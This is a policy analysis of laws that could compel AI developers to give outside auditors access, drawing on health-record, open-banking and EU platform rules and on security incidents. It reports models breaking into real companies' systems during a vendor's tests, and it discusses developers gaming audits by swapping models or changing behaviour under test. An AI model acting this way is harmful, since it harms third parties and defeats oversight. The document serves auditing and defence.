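The Act's list of systemic risks includes public security and public health, so a researcher could argue that the list covers help with biological weapons, but nobody has tested this argument. Even under a broad reading, the Act would be hard to apply to an internal prototype, such as the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because it regulates services that people in the EU use.

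OpenAI could challenge its designation, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando did. Both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. Amazon won permission to postpone publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision.

### A regulator between auditor and developer

Under Article 40(4), a regulator makes the decisions that customers make in open banking by giving consent. Researchers don't need the platform's goodwill, and the platform receives a precise order instead of an open-ended demand. The regulator also screens out careless applicants, who might otherwise discredit the careful ones. If access to AI systems worked the same way, developers would have little reason to complain that the state was letting in outsiders without checking them.

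Regulators review data requests too slowly for most AI audits. A regulator can take 80 working days just to decide on a request, while 20 is enough for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

Most of that time goes into checking things that rarely change, such as the researcher's employer, funding and computer security. An AI regulator could check these when it licenses an auditor and renew the licence every year or two. It would then need to judge only the request itself. For common audit questions, it could publish standard lists of data, queries and internal signals, and a licensed auditor could demand the listed items directly from the developer. The regulator would rule only on unusual requests, such as access to a model's weights, and could do so within days if it had enough technical staff.

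The rules would also have to settle what happens when the regulator is late. Under the European scheme, delay does not harm the platform, which doesn't have to share its data until an order arrives. For audits before a model's release, the law could make the release wait for the regulator's decision, giving the developer a reason to want a prompt one. Otherwise, the auditor should receive everything on the standard list by default while the regulator considers the rest of the request.

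## The exceptions firms use to refuse or delay access

All of these laws excuse data holders in some circumstances. A hospital shouldn't send a patient's file to a stranger, and a bank shouldn't open its systems to an app with no security. But an exception can cancel the duty to give access if the firm can create the excuse itself. A software vendor doesn't control privacy law, but it can decline every contract and then claim that the parties never agreed.

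### Ten exceptions in the health rules

ONC's information-blocking regulation, 45 CFR Part 171, has ten exceptions. An exception protects a firm only if the firm meets all its conditions "at all relevant times", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations.

| Exception | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Withholding records to protect a patient or someone else | Reasonable belief in the risk; a clinician's judgment about that patient, or data that seem wrong; no broader than necessary |
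| Privacy | Withholding records when the law requires a consent that is missing, or when the patient objects | Consistent practice, with written policies or documented reasons |
| Security | Restricting access to protect records | Tailored to a specific risk; consistent and non-discriminatory |
| Infeasibility | Refusing a request the firm can't meet | One of several listed situations; written reasons within 10 business days |
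| System performance | Maintenance, or limits on an app that slows the system | No longer than necessary; consistent and non-discriminatory |
| Protecting care access | Limiting sharing that could expose people to legal action over lawful reproductive care | Good-faith belief in the risk; no broader than necessary |
| Manner | Supplying records in a different form | Technically unable, or "cannot reach agreeable terms"; then a ranked list of alternatives |
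| Fees | Charging, with a reasonable profit | Objective criteria related to cost; no surcharge for competitors |
| Licensing | Requiring a licence for technology needed to reach the records | Talks begin within 10 business days and finish within 30; reasonable royalty |
| TEFCA manner | Supplying records only through the national network | Both sides belong to it |

The harm and privacy exceptions mostly depend on facts outside a vendor's control, such as a clinician's judgment or a patient's refusal to consent. The manner exception gives a vendor more discretion, because the vendor decides how hard to negotiate.

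TechTarget's *HTI-3 final rule updates information blocking exceptions* explains that one of the situations listed as infeasible is when a holder can't separate records it may withhold from records it could share. This would matter for AI because a chatbot transcript can contain both evidence that a safeguard failed and a user's medical history.

### The changes ONC proposed and then postponed

In December 2025, ONC proposed narrowing several exceptions as part of a package called HTI-5. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte sets out the details.

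| Ground for refusing or limiting access | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The parties agree terms under the manner exception | Any terms they both accept | No protection for terms that are off-market, take-it-or-leave-it or unconscionable |
| The firm has offered alternatives | Two alternatives are enough, if the firm doesn't give the "same" access to a "substantial number" of "similarly situated" requesters | The firm must offer every listed alternative, and can't refuse if it gives anyone "analogous" access; or ONC abolishes this ground |
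| A third party wants to alter records | The firm can refuse most such requests | Abolish |
| Both sides belong to TEFCA | The firm can insist on using the network | Abolish |

ONC mainly worried that firms could manipulate words such as "substantial" and "similarly situated" to keep out competitors and others whom patients and doctors wanted to have access. It also thought the security and harm exceptions could already deal with a third party who might corrupt a patient's file. ONC suggested that the TEFCA network might not need an exception to attract members.

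None of these changes has taken effect. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule released in October, amends Parts 170 and 172 of the regulations but not Part 171. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record-software vendors, said ONC had taken its concerns seriously and deferred the changes to allow more time to consider them. The group has a reason to welcome the delay because its members benefit from broad exceptions.

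In guidance published alongside the proposal, ONC interprets the manner exception as generally requiring a firm to supply all the information requested. ONC also confirms that obstructing automated tools, including AI agents, can count as interference.

### Real Time v. PointClickCare

The main court test of the exceptions, *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc.*, began with a dispute over nursing-home records. PointClickCare stores electronic records for more than half of American nursing homes. Real Time Medical Systems, a Maryland company, searches such records for small changes that can precede a crisis like sepsis, and alerts the staff. About 1,400 of its 1,700 nursing homes use PointClickCare, and they gave Real Time logins to collect the data. Real Time used bots because downloading the data by hand would have taken 450 people working around the clock.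 PointClickCare did not object for about eight years, according to Judge Wynn's opinion for the appeals court (2025).

Around 2020 or 2021, PointClickCare began to consider offering a competing product. In November 2022 it introduced CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, and Real Time set up a team to solve them by hand. The companies began discussing a merger in May 2023, and Real Time disclosed its methods, customers and finances. That October, PointClickCare introduced puzzles that people couldn't read, and locked out accounts that failed to solve them. By early November, Real Time had lost access to the records of more than 700 nursing homes.

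Engineers at the two companies worked on a plan for PointClickCare to supply about 30% of the data through its commercial API and export the rest, so Real Time would no longer need bots. Real Time offered to pay. The engineers were about a third of the way through building the API connection when PointClickCare stopped discussing the plan. In December it refused both the export and any change to its standard contract, which barred Real Time from developing products that PointClickCare considered directly competitive. Real Time sued the following month.

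PointClickCare conceded that unreadable puzzles and lockouts amounted to information blocking unless an exception applied. It claimed the manner, performance and security exceptions. A federal judge in Maryland rejected all three in July 2024 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the case is decided. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the order in March 2025. Both courts held that PointClickCare had to prove an exception applied, and it had little evidence.

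Under the manner exception, PointClickCare argued that the two sides "cannot reach agreeable terms" and that it could therefore offer a standard dataset containing about 30% of what Real Time needed. Wynn held that "cannot" implies that the firm made reasonable efforts to agree and can state why they failed. PointClickCare couldn't explain why it had ended the talks, even when judges asked. Under PointClickCare's reading of the rule, any vendor could avoid the duty to provide access by refusing to agree.

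The only concrete data on performance were two charts from April 2023, six months before the lockouts. PointClickCare had no evidence that its system ran faster after Real Time halved its downloads and then halved them again.

PointClickCare argued that the security risk from bots was "an obvious point that should not require documentation". But Real Time held the highest security certification in its field, and there was no evidence it had ever been breached. PointClickCare could have asked Real Time which accounts were genuine. Both the performance and security exceptions also require consistent treatment, and one of PointClickCare's exhibits showed a user making well over 5,000 requests a day for more than six months before the company put that user on its watch list.

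The ruling concerns who was likely to win, and Wynn left open whether PointClickCare could later prove that bots harmed its system. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in April 2025, and PointClickCare asked the trial court to dismiss the case that June (Perlman, 2025, *Health Records Co. Looks To Toss Patient Data Access Case*). According to *The Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare Casebook*, by the blogger healthapiguy, the company also accuses Real Time of misconduct for using bots in breach of the nursing homes' contracts and refusing reasonable fees.

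### How a state claim carried the federal duty

The Cures Act doesn't let private parties sue over information blocking. Real Time instead sued for unfair competition under Maryland law, which covers harming another's business by "unfair methods of any sort", and used the federal violation as evidence of unfairness. The Fourth Circuit allowed this because the state claim was more than a relabeled federal claim. A federal court in California had used similar reasoning in *Intus Care v. RTZ* in 2024.

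The American Hospital Association and the EHR Association, which represents software vendors, argued that Congress had left enforcement to the health department and that what counts as blocking should be understood the same way nationwide. Wynn accepted that their concern about predictability was genuine but found no sign that Congress had meant to displace state law.

Few AI auditors could copy Real Time's approach, because Real Time was a competitor that stood to lose its customers. A nonprofit such as METR doesn't compete with OpenAI and would struggle to show that a refusal had damaged its business. If an AI law relied on state unfair-competition claims, it would protect a developer's commercial rivals better than auditors working for the public.

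### Exceptions for banks and platforms

The American open banking rule, made under Section 1033, would let a bank refuse an outside company access on risk-management grounds. The refusal must relate to a specific, known risk, such as the company's weak data security, and the bank must apply the same standard to everyone. It must also record its reason and tell the company promptly, though the rule sets no specific deadline. These conditions resemble those of the health security exception, but the bank doesn't have to offer an alternative, so a small app with a disputed security record could have no access during the dispute.

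Section 1033 itself also exempts confidential commercial information, including an algorithm that produces credit scores. An AI law that copied this exemption would let firms withhold the model from auditors. The CFPB's rule narrows the exemption by stating that information isn't exempt merely because it is an input to or output of such an algorithm. An AI auditor with only this protection might get query results but no internal signals from the model.

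Article 40(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act is narrower. A platform has 15 days to contest a regulator's order on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would threaten security or confidentiality, which expressly includes trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access, or other data that would be sufficient for the research. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. A trade secret claim can therefore change the form of access without ending the request.

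There is almost no data on how often firms invoke each exception. ONC sorts its complaint counts by who complained and who was accused, and firms don't have to report when they rely on an exception. The CFPB's rule can't be enforced for now, and by mid-September 2026 platforms had not yet received an order that they could contest under Article 40(5).

### The pleas AI developers already make

Lawsuits provide better evidence of what AI developers are likely to argue. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over AI and other automated systems and lists the recurring arguments against disclosure. The table combines its findings with evidence from the voluntary audits of 2026.

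| Developer's plea | Closest existing exception | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Article 40(5); Section 1033's exemption; health licensing | Copyright suits against OpenAI and Meta; Anthropic's redactions of METR's work |
| User privacy | Health privacy exception | Copyright suit against OpenAI |
| Security of the weights | Health security exception; Article 40(5) | Not among the recurring arguments that Cen and colleagues list |
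| Model version unavailable | Infeasibility; lack of data under Article 40(5) | Hugging Face investigation; disputes over retained versions and logs in the OpenAI suit |
| Substitute interface or material | Health manner exception | Disputes over the format of access in both copyright suits |
| Cost of compute | Health fees and infeasibility exceptions | Arguments about burden and cost in both copyright suits |

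Firms will probably cite trade secrets most often, because almost everything an auditor wants from inside a company is confidential. The health rules have no general exception for trade secrets, but they let a firm license its technology on reasonable terms, which can include confidentiality. AI lawmakers could similarly let a developer restrict what an auditor copies or publishes, without letting it withhold the material.

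A developer may also offer a description of its system instead of access to it. Cen and colleagues examined 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Some judges thought published descriptions of the method were enough. But an audit of the code of FST, a program based on the same method, found that it discarded some weakly informative DNA data. The descriptions omitted this step, and researchers later showed that it could overstate the likelihood of guilt. An AI auditor who accepted a developer's description of a filter could miss a similar flaw.

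A developer can delete or lock a model version and then refuse access because the version is unavailable. OpenAI may have had sound reasons to encrypt the model behind the Hugging Face incident, but a law that accepted unavailability without question would reward developers who encrypted models to avoid scrutiny. The law would also need to require developers to preserve released models, models involved in serious incidents, and the logs of both for a fixed period. A developer that failed to preserve them should lose the exception.

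Compute costs have caused little trouble in the voluntary audits, where OpenAI and Anthropic gave the auditors free use of their models. They may cause more once audits are compulsory and the developer no longer chooses the auditor. Running a large model thousands of times is expensive, so a developer could fairly ask the auditor to justify an unusually large request. It shouldn't be able to cite its ordinary running costs as proof that access is infeasible.

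### Drafting exceptions that don't swallow the duty

The developer should have to prove that an exception applies. PointClickCare would have had a much better chance if Real Time had needed to disprove each exception, because PointClickCare held the server records. Cen and colleagues describe the same problem in AI lawsuits, where a challenger can't justify a request without information that only the developer has. According to healthapiguy, the EHR Association and AHA object that documenting negotiations is too much work for organisations that receive countless requests. This objection has some merit for a small hospital, but much less for a frontier developer that faces only a few audits.

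A developer that withholds an item should have to give a narrow written reason that identifies the item, the specific harm it fears and why a milder restriction wouldn't work. PointClickCare's "obvious point" would fail this test immediately. A developer with good lawyers could still write something plausible, so the rule works only if someone checks the reason. If the reason is itself sensitive, for example because it describes a weakness in the developer's security, the auditor could receive a summary and the adjudicator the full version. If the reason is rejected, the developer shouldn't be allowed to offer a new one unless the facts have changed.

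An AI law should set a deadline for developers to respond to access requests. A developer that missed it would lose the exception, as a health-record holder does under the health infeasibility rule. The 10 business days allowed by that rule would take up half of a 20-day model evaluation, so an AI law could allow two days for items on a standard list and perhaps five for unusual requests. A deadline alone would encourage quick refusals, and a developer could use up the audit period in disputes even if it lost them all. The law should therefore also pause the audit period while a dispute is pending.

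**A firm that withholds access should have to provide an alternative that answers the audit question.** PointClickCare's alternative contained less than a third of the necessary data. A fixed list of substitutes would also be risky, because Goyal and colleagues found that extra transcripts could replace access to a hidden layer for one model but not for another. The legal test should therefore be whether the substitute supports the same finding with similar confidence. If a model version is unavailable, the developer might restore an encrypted copy under supervision or provide the nearest saved version. If no substitute will do, as when the only logs no longer exist, the auditor should report what she couldn't assess.

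**An outsider should decide access disputes quickly.** Real Time got its injunction two months after asking for it, and more than nine months after the lockouts began. That was soon enough to save its business but would be too slow for an audit before a model's release. The kind of technical arbitrator Kalkar and colleagues propose could rule within days, and a court could hear appeals. Whether access should continue during an appeal depends on how much harm a wrong ruling could do. If an arbitrator wrongly lets an auditor send more queries or read logs at the developer's office, the harm is usually limited. But a stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled, so any order that lets weights leave the developer's control should not take effect until the appeal is decided.

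## Security risks of compelled access and ways to reduce them

Few audits need a copy of a model's weights, and the other things auditors ask for carry smaller risks. Developers reasonably argue that each additional outsider gives attackers another way in. However, as of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI auditor leaking a developer's weights, trade secrets or user data. The nearest case reportedly involved a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

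The lack of a known leak is only mildly reassuring. Very few auditors have had deep access, and neither auditors nor developers would have much reason to publicise a small leak. A law mandating access would also bring in more auditors, including some that no developer would have chosen.

### Four threats

The most serious threat is theft of the model's weights. A thief could run the model without paying for it and strip out its safeguards, which would harm the public as well as the developer. The risk is much lower if auditors can run tests on the model but can't download it.

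Someone can also copy a model by collecting many of its answers and training a second model to imitate them. Any customer can try this, so an audit of a public model adds little risk unless the auditor gets a much larger query allowance. Output probabilities give a copier more information than the answers alone. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) think contracts could deal with much of this risk, and suggest more tentatively that software might detect the systematic queries that copying requires.

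Leaks of user data or trade secrets come mainly from outside-the-box access. A leaked chat log harms a user who never agreed to an audit, and a leaked training method harms the developer. Some leaks don't involve files. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

An honest auditor may still have weaker security than the developer. An attacker who steals the auditor's login gets the same access. If the auditor was testing a version of the model without safeguards, the attacker can get help that the public version would refuse.

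| What the auditor gets | Main added risk | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a public model | Slight, since customers can send them too | Developer |
| Queries to an unreleased model, or one without safeguards | Misuse by anyone who steals the login | Public |
| Output probabilities or activations through an interface | Easier copying; clues to the model's design | Developer |
| A copy of the weights | Theft of the whole model | Developer and public |
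| Logs, training data and documents | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or safeguard weaknesses | Users, developer and public |

The four access levels are therefore a poor guide to how much security an audit needs. A stolen login to an unsafeguarded model with strong hacking capabilities could do more damage than stolen activations from an older model, even though the login gives only black-box access.

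### Incidents at developers and their contractors

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, using the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

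This incident supports the developers' case better than any other. One worker's login apparently exposed a model that Anthropic had kept from the public, and a legal duty to give auditors access would create more such logins. But Anthropic gave this contractor access voluntarily, and it had offered the same model to almost 50 other organisations so that they could secure their own software. A company that shares a model so widely can't easily argue that giving one vetted auditor access would be an intolerable risk.

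Testing tools can also be a weak point. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October break-in at Comet, which makes software for evaluating AI applications. The intruder started with a key from an inactive account without administrator rights and obtained 29 API keys, which let programs call AI models. Comet isn't an auditor, but auditors hold similar keys. These would be much less useful to a thief if they expired when the audit ended.

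The same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Cathedral's draft, as reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access, but said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations, and that it cut them off the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data.

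This episode supports both sides of the debate over auditors. Ordinary suppliers already expose developers to intruders, so auditors would add to an existing problem rather than create a new one, but each supplier is still another way in. The intrusion also suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its office software, which matters when deciding what an embedded evaluator may see. An evaluator can read Slack without any route to the weights, but that access still exposes secrets, so the evaluator's Slack account needs as much protection as an employee's.

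Employees can also be a threat. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room he had no authority to enter. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September. The company dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

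If the charge is true, an insider who had presumably passed the company's hiring checks still tried to spy on it. An embedded evaluator could do the same. But OpenAI accepts this risk whenever it hires an engineer, and giving six more people employee-like access would add little risk. Cameras and access records helped identify a suspect, and they would work equally well on visitors.

### A vendor whose tests reached real companies

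Auditors can also harm outsiders without leaking anything. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a security testing vendor. Irregular confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the test environment online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

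This is the clearest case of a mistake in an outside test harming other people, though it was not an auditor's leak, since no weights or user data leaked from the developers. An audit law should require someone to check that a test environment is isolated before a model runs in it without its usual safeguards. In these tests, that check would have mattered more than a confidentiality agreement.

### Cambridge Analytica

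The best-known leak of data through a researcher happened at Facebook. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a personality quiz app. Facebook said about 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, and it estimated that Kogan could have obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, in breach of Facebook's rules. Facebook learned of this in 2015 and accepted assurances that the data would be deleted, but press reports in 2018 revealed that copies had survived.

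In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which platforms often cite when they refuse researchers access, Aleksandr Kogan got Facebook users' data through an interface open to ordinary app developers, not a scheme for vetted researchers. He used a company he had set up, and Facebook didn't check what happened to the data afterwards. The case is a good argument against letting an auditor take away millions of users' records on a promise not to misuse them, but a much weaker one against letting an auditor read a sample of logs on the developer's own machine and leave with a table of totals.

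### Keeping both the model and the tests private

Auditors also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, those questions may end up in the training data, and a high score will then mean little. Tests of hacking or biological skills can themselves contain dangerous information.

Bucknall and colleagues define this as a "mutual privacy" problem. Let P be the set of things each side wants to keep from the other, and R the set of things each side needs from the other. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

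- P(developer) ∩ R(auditor), such as activations the auditor wants to study;
- P(auditor) ∩ R(developer), such as a record of her activity that would show she stayed within the agreed limits but would also reveal her questions.

An AI developer could make its model behave differently during an audit. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, cars recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran more cleanly until it ended. A car maker needs software to detect the test because someone else has the car, whereas an AI developer usually hosts the model and knows when an auditor is testing it.

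Most outside evaluators work through the developer's API and have to trust the developer's promise not to record their queries, which worries test writers. The ARC-AGI team, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

Developers might be able to help auditors if they could watch the tests. After an early audit by ARC, the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think auditors could get much of the same benefit from better access and information. Auditors working this way might sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew, but that seems acceptable in exchange for an independent result. They could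 also explain their methods to the developer after the tests.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn legislators that a badly designed legal requirement could seriously compromise the security of models. Developers currently have most of the bargaining power because they can walk away, but such a requirement could reverse the imbalance. A duty not to block access therefore needs security rules from the start.

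### On-site rooms

Many industries protect confidential material by making the auditor come to it. For AI, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The developer puts the documents, logs or a running model on a computer with no outside connection.
2. The auditor leaves her own devices outside, and an escort may accompany her.
3. She reads the material, runs her tests and writes notes on that computer.
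4. A reviewer checks the notes for secrets before she takes them away.

An auditor in such a room can do almost anything that doesn't involve removing data. She can read source code, study activations or go through an incident log line by line. The room protects well against theft and against hackers who might break into her own office.

On-site reading also slows the auditor down. Outside specialists have to travel, and she can't bring her usual tools. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to delegate most of their reading to AI agents, so an auditor in an isolated room would need the developer to install a suitable model for her. If the developer reviews her notes, it also learns what she suspects before she has finished, so an outside reviewer would be better. Illinois will let developers require on-site reading and restrict notes, but its Act doesn't specify who should review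 the notes.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would have to trust that summary, so she should at least choose the model or the questions it answers.

### Vetting auditors

Vetting should cover the auditor's organisation as well as the person. A background check can reveal a conflict of interest or a criminal record, but not whether the auditor's laptop is secure. Charnock and colleagues list controls from other industries that reduce the damage when vetting fails, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role needs, and logs of who opened which file.

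The amount of vetting should depend on how sensitive the access is. A fairness auditor who sends queries to a public model needs little vetting, but someone who reads a list of safeguard weaknesses needs a great deal. If every auditor had to meet the highest standard, few small groups or academics could take part.

Who vets auditors matters as much as how strict the vetting is. A developer that can reject an auditor on unexplained security grounds effectively has a veto. The regulator that licenses auditors could vet them instead and let the developer object with evidence, as under the EU's rules for appointed experts. The developer might know something the regulator doesn't, such as an auditor's links to a competitor.

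### Interfaces with limits, and what open banking adds

An auditor can also work remotely through a purpose-built interface. She sends inputs to the model and receives replies, probabilities or activations from the layers she has permission to study. The model runs on the developer's servers, and its weights stay there. Higher tiers of access could let her obtain gradients or fine-tune the model on the same servers.

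Limiting how much data anyone can download would protect the weights without hindering many audits. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. One layer's activations at one point in a text might be about 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. An auditor who took one such reading from each of 3,000 transcripts, the most that Goyal and colleagues used per model, would download about 48 megabytes, roughly a three-thousandth of the size of the weights. The limit would prevent someone from copying the full weights, but not from training an imitation on the model's replies.

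Open banking is a useful precedent because official interfaces replaced much of the screen scraping that apps did with customers' passwords. An app with a customer's password could see everything she could, and often do everything she could, until she changed the password. The bank also had trouble telling the app from a thief. With an official interface, the customer logs in at her own bank, which gives the app a digital token covering only the agreed accounts and uses. She or the bank can cancel the token without changing the password.

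This design is better, but there is little good evidence on how many breaches it prevented. Complaints about the old method reached court, and Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle claims that it had collected more data than it needed and had obtained passwords through screens that looked like the banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing. An official interface doesn't protect data after an app has received it. Facebook's interface was also official, and Kogan could collect so much through it because it gave apps far more data than the person using them could properly agree to share.

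AI developers could apply the same idea by giving each auditor a separate account, not an employee's login, and limiting it to one audit and one set of models. Employee-like access is harder to limit this way because it is meant to let evaluators look around. Developers could let embedded evaluators read widely but restrict what they can download or change.

The interface also creates records. The developer needs some of them to spot copying or a stolen login, but the records can also reveal the auditor's tests. A neutral third party could hold the detailed logs and alert the developer only when something looks wrong. Bucknall and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that can see the whole evaluation, but expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

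### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. It lets two parties who don't trust each other run a test together:

1. They agree on the program that will run the test.
2. A server loads the program into the enclave.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program it loaded, and both sides check it.
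4. The developer supplies the encrypted weights, the auditor supplies her encrypted questions, and each releases the key only to the enclave.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried this across their own systems, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The trial tested the method only on public material, the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, so neither side had secrets at stake.

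Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model in August 2026. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that before this, either the testers risked exposing their questions or the developer risked exposing its weights.

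The pilot is good evidence that an enclave can protect real secrets on both sides, at least for a small model and a fixed set of questions. Neither announcement gives the cost or says how much the enclave slowed the tests. OpenMined had worked on its software for nearly a decade, and it thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff, so other developers probably could not install an enclave quickly. The enclave ran on Google's cloud. The signed statement reduces the need to trust Google, but a sceptical auditor might prefer hardware that another company runs.

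Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools generally need to handle large computations more efficiently. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has agreed to do research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

Enclaves suit an auditor who knows her questions in advance, but someone looking for a hidden fault often chooses each test based on the last result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an OpenMined workflow in which the researcher proposes questions and the model's owner must approve them before she gets answers. If the owner needs a day to approve each new question, an investigation with 20 rounds would take four working weeks, even if the owner refused none. It would help to approve common types of test in advance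 and have a neutral reviewer consider the rest.

### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

Even a thorough audit is of little use if the developer releases a different model. Cryptographers have proposed a way to check without revealing the weights:

1. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the auditor. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.
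2. During the audit, the developer attaches proofs that the answers came from the model with that fingerprint.
3. After release, the developer does the same for a sample of customers' answers.
4. The auditor checks the proofs and compares the fingerprints.

The proofs in the second and third steps can be zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A correct fingerprint alone isn't enough, because a developer could hand over the fingerprint of one model and run another. The proofs would reveal the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues simulated, if the auditor knew which input each proof covered.

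These proofs take far more computation than the model's answer, so producing them for every reply from a large model isn't practical yet. Spot checks would take less computation, but they would work only if the developer couldn't predict which answers the auditor would pick. An enclave could provide similar assurance by signing a statement of which model it had loaded. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with arbitrary version numbers that reveal nothing about a model's design. Version numbers would take almost no effort and prevent honest confusion, but they wouldn't stop a developer from lying about which model it used.

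A matching fingerprint also verifies only the components used to compute it. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its hidden instructions, its filters and the method it uses to choose each word, as well as its weights. If the fingerprint covers only the weights, the developer could switch off a filter the day after the audit and the fingerprint would still match. The fingerprint should therefore include those other components, or the auditor should keep testing the public service. The highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define would let auditors rule out significant deception by the developer, but they think auditors can't yet reach it.

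### Choosing protections that leave room for the audit

| Protection | What the auditor can still do | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Read documents and logs; study a model's internals | Remote work; using her own tools; keeping her suspicions private |
| Vetting and temporary accounts | Everything the role allows | Work by small or newly formed groups |
| Interface with limits | Query the model; study chosen activations | Following a clue beyond her tier |
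| Secure enclave | Run private tests without exposing them | Changing the test as she learns |
| Proof of the model's identity | Confirm which model answered | Nothing, except through cost and delay |

Auditors have the stronger argument for most requests. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with potential buyers and security testers. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can probably deal with the risks of wider access. Both groups want deeper audits and include people who would carry them out, so they have an incentive to be optimistic, but the incidents so far are consistent with their view. Shorter-lived credentials, narrower accounts or better checks on test environments would have addressed most of the weaknesses in those incidents.

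Developers' security objections are strongest against giving auditors copies of the weights and against allowing remote access to dangerous models that lack safeguards. Leaving the right to take weights away out of an audit law would barely limit audits, since auditors can use every known technique on the developer's own machines. For models that lack safeguards, it seems fair to require auditors to work on-site or through a tightly monitored connection.

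None of these measures controls what the published report says. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over that, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). A developer that has kept its weights in an enclave shouldn't also be able to veto the report's conclusions.

A developer could also comply with every request and still ruin an audit by imposing too many protections at once. An auditor confined to a room, with no notes, ten approved questions and an escort who reports to the head of safety, would formally have access but could not use it effectively. Protections should therefore be controlled as strictly as exceptions. The developer should have to say which of the four threats each restriction addresses, and the auditor should be able to challenge any restriction before the same arbitrator.

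## US court decisions on compelled access and uninvited testing

A developer whose security objections failed could still ask a court to strike down the access law. No American court appears to have ruled on a law that gives outside auditors access to an AI model, so the best guidance comes from cases about pesticides, cigarettes, farms, hotels and drug prices. Under those cases, a carefully drafted access law could survive. Without such a law, antitrust law gives auditors almost no help in getting access, and developers can block or sue many uninvited testers.

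### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety data before it could sell a pesticide, and objected to the agency's plans to publish some of the data and use it when judging competitors' products.

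The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so publishing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law explicitly allowed some publication, and Monsanto submitted data anyway in return for permission to sell. The Court found no taking there, because Monsanto knew the terms of the exchange and the exchange served a legitimate public purpose.

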